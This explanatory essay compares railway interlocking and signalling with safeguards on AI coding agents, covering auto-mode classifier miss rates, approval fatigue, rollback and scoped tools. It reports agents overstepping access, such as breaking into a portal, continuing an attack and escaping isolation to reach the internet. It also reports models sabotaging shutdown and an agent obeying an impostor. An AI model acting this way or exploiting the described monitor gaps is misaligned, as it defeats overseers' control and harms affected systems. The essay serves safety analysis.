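Rollback means restoring the earlier state, so the company has to keep the original records for longer than the slowest likely detection would take. An hour of history is enough if the monitor reports a problem after 60 seconds, but useless if the problem surfaces after three months. The agent also mustn't be able to erase that history. Claude Code's default rules block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

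Rollback can't undo sending an email or showing a file to a stranger. Another limitation is that the formula counts actions, and one action can have many consequences. Mythos 5 published its package once, and halting the model afterwards would not have stopped other systems from installing it. For an action like that, even one mistake before a halt is too many, so the action has to be checked before the agent takes it.

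### Asking a person every time

Coding agents traditionally ask the user before they run a command, but users approve almost every request. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code in an earlier account and 97% in its August 2026 figures.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom an outside vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts, about 5% rejected it.

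Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their judgement to auto mode's would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. A second reviewer, like a second detector on a railway, adds little if it misses the same dangers as the first.

The experiment has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Careful reviewers would surely do better, but even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them reliable.

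Asking users to approve a whole plan might work better than asking them to approve each command, because plans are easier to judge and there are fewer of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but many presumably do so because they want something else, not because they have spotted a danger. Nobody has reported how many dangerous plans users catch.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

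### What the automatic check misses

Auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts each proposed action into "allow" or "block". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and keeps out instructions an attacker has planted in a file. But the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

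A quick filter examines each action first, and a slower stage reconsiders only what the filter flags. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
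| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the 17% comes from only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history. Precise permissions would help by leaving less for the classifier to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks information about the user's systems.

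The second stage reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, using the quick filter alone would stop about one more dangerous action but wrongly block roughly 800 more safe ones. Few programmers would accept that for every action. But if only one action in 100 were irreversible, skipping the second stage for those alone would add about eight false blocks, which seems worthwhile.

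When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available. This is a useful backstop, but dangerous actions can still get through. If an agent tried three, and the classifier independently missed each with 17% probability, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Harmless work can also reach the 20-block limit, since 5,000 actions would produce about 20 false blocks at a rate of 0.4%.

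Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, which cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%, and the gain held on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the latest Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions, and every attempt failed. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate without it was only 0.09%.

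Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment implies that they should do so in a separate, deliberate review, not by answering one more prompt after dozens of others.

### Withholding authority when the facts are missing

An automatic check usually judges the action that the agent proposes. The Reconstructive Authority Model, by Fernandez, first asks whether anyone knows enough to judge it. It describes the agent's knowledge at time $t$ as a “coverage envelope”:

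$$\mathcal{E}(t) = (S_p(t), \mathcal{H}(t), \delta(t))$$

Here $S_p$ is what the system can prove, $\mathcal{H}$ is the list of assumptions it has declared, and $\delta$ is whatever matters but is unobserved. A function $F$ takes this envelope and a requested class of actions $\alpha$. It can grant all of $\alpha$, grant a narrower class $\alpha'$, refuse, or return $\bot$, which means there isn't enough information to decide. Both refusal and $\bot$ stop the action. The system repeats the calculation at every step and does not carry earlier approvals forward.

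In Fernandez's example, an agent has approved a \$10,000 transfer for a low-risk customer. Before the money moves, the customer's apparent location changes, another session shows odd behaviour, and a regulatory alert appears. A system that compares only its proven facts may detect nothing. The model halts because it can no longer establish that the customer's behaviour is normal.

In a simulation of 100,000 steps, with only a tenth of the relevant facts provable, 42.3% of the actions a conventional system carried out were invalid. The new model carried out no invalid actions and never halted unnecessarily. Neither result is surprising, because the model's function checks exactly the conditions that define a valid action in the simulation. A quarter of the simulated changes were in “emergent factors” that no proof covers. The published function doesn't check those factors, so the simulation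 presumably didn't treat changes in them as making an action invalid.

Fernandez also claims that the model prevents invalid actions at any level of coverage, but his own argument against conventional systems contradicts this. Two situations can look identical to the agent even though a hidden fact makes the transfer invalid in one of them. Any rule based on what the agent observes must give the same answer in both, so it either blocks a valid transfer or allows an invalid one. If such hidden facts always exist, as Fernandez assumes, only a system that never acts can avoid every invalid action. In practice, the model has to rely on declared assumptions about what the agent can't observe, and those assumptions can be false.

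The model is useful mainly because it makes those assumptions explicit. Anthropic's list would have included “This machine has no internet access”, and someone could have tested that before each exercise. Anthropic names that test among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. Fernandez acknowledges that the model still needs trials on real workloads, and that it would halt indefinitely if a required fact could never be observed. He says the operator should then improve observation or relax the requirement, but not override the halt. An operator under pressure may see little difference between relaxing the requirement and overriding the halt.

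### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

An agent that stops every few minutes loses much of its value, and people work around its restrictions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off. Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were drifting towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. That figure may partly reflect which engineers chose auto mode, and it doesn't measure the value of the changes.

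The objection is convincing against frequent prompts, which interrupt the work and, on Anthropic's evidence, stop few dangerous commands. It is much weaker against limits that don't involve a person. The record-merging agent can complete thousands of merges without asking anything if it works within a total limit, keeps the originals and passes its batch checks. It would ask a user only before deleting something or acting outside the customer table.

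Such boundaries have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. It is also hard to list in advance everything an open-ended research task will need. A company may reasonably decide that a low-stakes job on replaceable files doesn't justify the effort.

Written instructions are easier to add than enforcement, but they don't replace it. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept its models off the internet. Yet Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, so the network should also have blocked the connection.

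Some loss of usefulness is an intended effect of the limit. If the agent researching Australian medical spending could only have read public pages, it would have had to report that some of the figures weren't public. That would have been a correct answer, and the person who asked could then have requested the data from Medicare.

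## Where does the comparison with railways fail?

Most of the limits suggested for the record-merging agent have a railway counterpart. A railway rule may depend on something that only trains have, so each pairing needs checking.

| Railway practice | Software counterpart | What makes it work on a railway | Does a software agent have that property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement authority | Scoped permission | A train on the rails can go only where the track leads, so one end point limits what it can hit | Rarely. An agent with a command line and a network connection can reach the same file in many ways |
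| Block section | Isolated workspace | Trains enter only along the track, past a signal | Sometimes, if someone has tested that the workspace is sealed |
| Interlocking | Check at execution | There are few enough routes for engineers to check every combination, and the points stay locked while a train passes | Yes for a few tools with fixed inputs, no for free-form commands |
| Running on sight | Small reversible steps | The driver can see an obstacle and stop before reaching it | Only if the effects of each step show before the next one, and someone can undo them |

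### How railways closed their world

Most of the third column depends on a closed world, in which everything that matters is on a known list and designers can treat anything else as absent. Early railways were not closed worlds. The University of Warwick notes describe passengers who rode on the roof, as they had on stagecoaches, and leapt off to retrieve a hat. The notes call what followed "a process of circumscription". Railways policed the tracks, locked passengers into trains, imposed a standard time and defined each employee's duties. Interlocking continued the process by linking signals and points, which until then could all move independently.

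Engineers can check a small railway layout completely. *Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on formal verification, uses a layout with eight train routes. Engineers describe its track sections, signals and routes, add a model of the interlocking, and then use a program to check whether a signal could ever show green when it isn't safe. Even if the routes could all be set independently, there would be only 256 combinations. By contrast, a 50-character command typed from 95 available characters has about $10^{99}$ possibilities, and although most are gibberish, nobody can list the rest.

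A closed world also makes numerical safety targets possible. In *Missing the Mark?*, Gabler and Hiremath set a limit for a signalling system of one failure to detect a train in 20 million hours. They divide this equally among 70 units: 60 axle counters, eight interlocking controllers, a power supply and a communications system. They can do this because the list of units is complete. Each unit is then allowed about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ dangerous failures an hour, which engineers can compare with failure data for its components. Gabler and Hiremath say such targets aren't sufficient for AI, which can fail in ways nobody foresaw even when its hardware works perfectly.

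Railways are only partly closed to outside hazards. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) distinguishes segregated metros, which have tunnels and platform doors, from open main lines, where drivers deal with trespassers, animals, floods and lineside fires. When equipment can't meet a safety condition, railways usually add a rule that makes people responsible for it. The British train driver's manual is 948 pages long. A company that copies interlocking for its AI agents but has nobody doing the driver's other work is missing part of the railway's safety system.

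### A train that chooses its own way

If trains can be governed because they operate in a closed environment, a train with an agent's freedom should also be hard to approve. Some researchers have proposed such trains, which would negotiate their own routes across an open network and continually revise their plans. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska conclude in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* that this kind of control is the least likely to ever be certifiable.

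The main difficulty in certifying a train that acts on stored beliefs and plans is that certification requires a specification of what the train will do. Learning and new information change those beliefs and plans, so the train may behave quite differently after approval. To handle unforeseen events without help, it would also need general rules and priorities, but railway rules are extensive and differ between European countries. Proving that the train would reach its decisions in time is also extremely hard.

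Haxthausen and colleagues propose a design that avoids most of this freedom. The interlocking still issues movement authorities. A conventional program, fully specified in advance, decides when to brake and when to switch to a fallback mode. AI only helps the train perceive its surroundings, alongside a conventional perception system. If the two systems report different distances to an obstacle, the program uses the shorter one. The AI doesn't learn in service, and a person takes over if a vital function fails permanently. Even with this design, they consider only freight trains, metros and trams certifiable, because they found no evidence of reliable obstacle detection above 120 km/h.

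This thought experiment assumes that the two perception systems fail independently. It is still useful here because both designs involve trains on rails with measurable brakes, and the freely negotiating train is much harder to certify because of how it decides what to do. Most general-purpose software agents resemble that train, since they make their own plans and revise them as they go.

### Effects without a distance

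*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that regulators can set speed limits and the spacing between trains so that each train has room to brake. This works because a train's position is a point on a line, and anyone with the data can calculate how close it is to danger.

A software agent has no safe default position like a railway signal's. Suppose an agent can read customer complaints and edit the company's public help pages. Each permission seems harmless, but if the agent pastes a complaint into a help page as an example, it publishes someone's personal details. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. Railway interlocking prevents harmful combinations of routes, but only because engineers listed the conflicts first.

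It can also be unclear what stopping the agent means. Perez notes that the developer of an AI system, the company using it and the operator of its computers can each halt only part of it.

Sometimes there is a rough substitute for distance. Perez cites a study of agents that drift towards a violation through small steps that each look sensible. A simple monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, which is enough for an automatic halt but hardly enough for a person to read what the agent has been doing. Because 3.7 steps is an average, some warnings come later.

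### When a restriction obstructs the goal

For Perez, the most important difference is that a train "resists stopping only through momentum", while a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and work around it. Railways have experience of evasion by people, such as drivers who "reset and go" after an automatic stop, but signal engineers never had to consider that the train itself might look for a way round a red signal. The OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending did something similar by breaking into one agency's portal after it failed to get data from another.

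In experiments, AI models can also resist being switched off. Perez describes work in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told explicitly to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions made most models more likely to resist.

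These results don't show how often resistance happens in ordinary use. Perez acknowledges that the scenarios are stylised and that models often suspect they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, lower than for most other kinds of misbehaviour, such as avoiding effort (26%). A 16% rate is still far too high for a safety system that relies on the agent's cooperation.

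An agent can also obey too readily. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Railways could be more trusting because a false alarm on a protected line mostly caused delay. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, carried detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels to warn the driver to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. An agent could likewise accept a simple request to pause from anyone, if pausing is safe, but it should verify who is asking before it deletes anything or transfers control.

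The best reply to the worry about resistance is that a model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into an action. Perez points out that conventional measures, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, can stop the program whatever the model writes. A company can therefore put the red signal where the agent can't reach it. The agent is then much more like a train, as long as every route to the outside world runs through programs the company controls. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet.

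### Should AI developers copy older industries?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make the strongest case that AI developers should adopt the working method of safety engineering, even if particular railway devices don't carry over. Safety engineers describe the system's surroundings, look for hazards, write safety requirements, add independent guards where they can't fully trust a component, and then set out the whole argument for others to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the AI safety frameworks they examined to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because they found only weak assurance, such as attacking a model to find its faults, and remedies that adjust the model itself.

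Such methods have already moved between very different industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, from the British nuclear industry in 1965 to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) concludes from past disasters that accidents come from a combination of causes across people, organisations and equipment. It argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safer with making it work better. A more accurate coding agent, for example, can still have permission to delete a live database.

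*The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay on a personal website, draws explicitly on interlocking, which it says binds an action "to the present state, not to the past decision". AI agents often receive their permissions long before they act, so the essay proposes the same check for them. It has little authority as a source, but what happened at Urda supports its argument, since the AVE there set off on an order that was seven minutes old.

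The case against copying these methods is that they need information AI developers don't have. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. The developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know where people will use it, and nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. They attribute every modern aircraft accident caused by failures in this engineering process to safety requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards, and none to software that failed to meet its requirements. An industry with decades of data still misses hazards, so a developer whose model might be used for almost anything will miss many more.

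Perez adds that each safety regime he studied developed around a concrete technology in a single domain, "which is what made it governable". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* goes further and rejects full autonomy. It argues that guardrails cover only the scope people gave them, while the agent can keep creating processes outside it.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

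A company shouldn't assume that its permission system is as safe as a railway interlocking just because the two look alike. But if it asks why interlocking works, it will see that it needs a complete list of what its agent can do, which it may not have. The objections to the comparison are strongest for agents that can do almost anything, and much weaker for an agent that does one job with a few tools.

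### Building a railway for the agent

Railways built their closed world, and a company could build one for its agent too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as constraining the world to match the engineers' model of it. For a refund agent, the company could replace general web and database access with one tool that takes an order number and an amount. Ordinary code would reject any amount above the original price and send the money only to the card used for the purchase. The agent then couldn't pay a stranger even if it completely misunderstood the customer.

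*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls fixed rules of this kind symbolic guardrails. It reports that they eliminated a large class of violations in agents built for a specific domain, without making the agents less useful. But some requirements still need a model's judgement. For example, the refund tool can't determine whether the customer's parcel arrived broken.

Railways already separate planning from permission in this way. In the signalling system Gabler and Hiremath describe, planning software only requests routes, and the interlocking checks each request. A bad plan should at worst delay trains, so an AI system could do the planning without proof that its plans are safe. A shield can do the interlocking's job for a software agent, as long as the shield's model of the world is accurate.

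Fixed rules make an agent less flexible. The refund agent can't give a customer half the money back and the rest as a voucher unless someone has built a tool for that. This matters little in a specific domain, because designers know most of the tasks in advance. But people often want a general agent for tasks that nobody listed, such as tracing an unfamiliar fault through several systems, and those tasks need broad access. Railways are inflexible in a similar way. A train can't swerve round an obstacle or deliver to a house, so lorries carry a great deal of freight.

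A company can recover some of the flexibility by dividing the work. An agent with broad read access could investigate the fault in a sealed copy of the systems and propose a repair. A narrow tool could apply the repair once a person has approved it. However, the copy may not reproduce the fault, and the person may approve a bad repair.

Railways divide their lines in a comparable way. Segregated metros can run without drivers, while most open lines still have them. Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains are an exception, running on an open network in a remote part of Western Australia. Erskine and Milburn say that the project satisfied the safety regulator without solving every problem of monitoring an open track. Few people live near those lines, which partly makes up for the lack of a barrier. An agent working on disposable test data has a similar advantage, but loses it when someone connects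 the agent to the live database.
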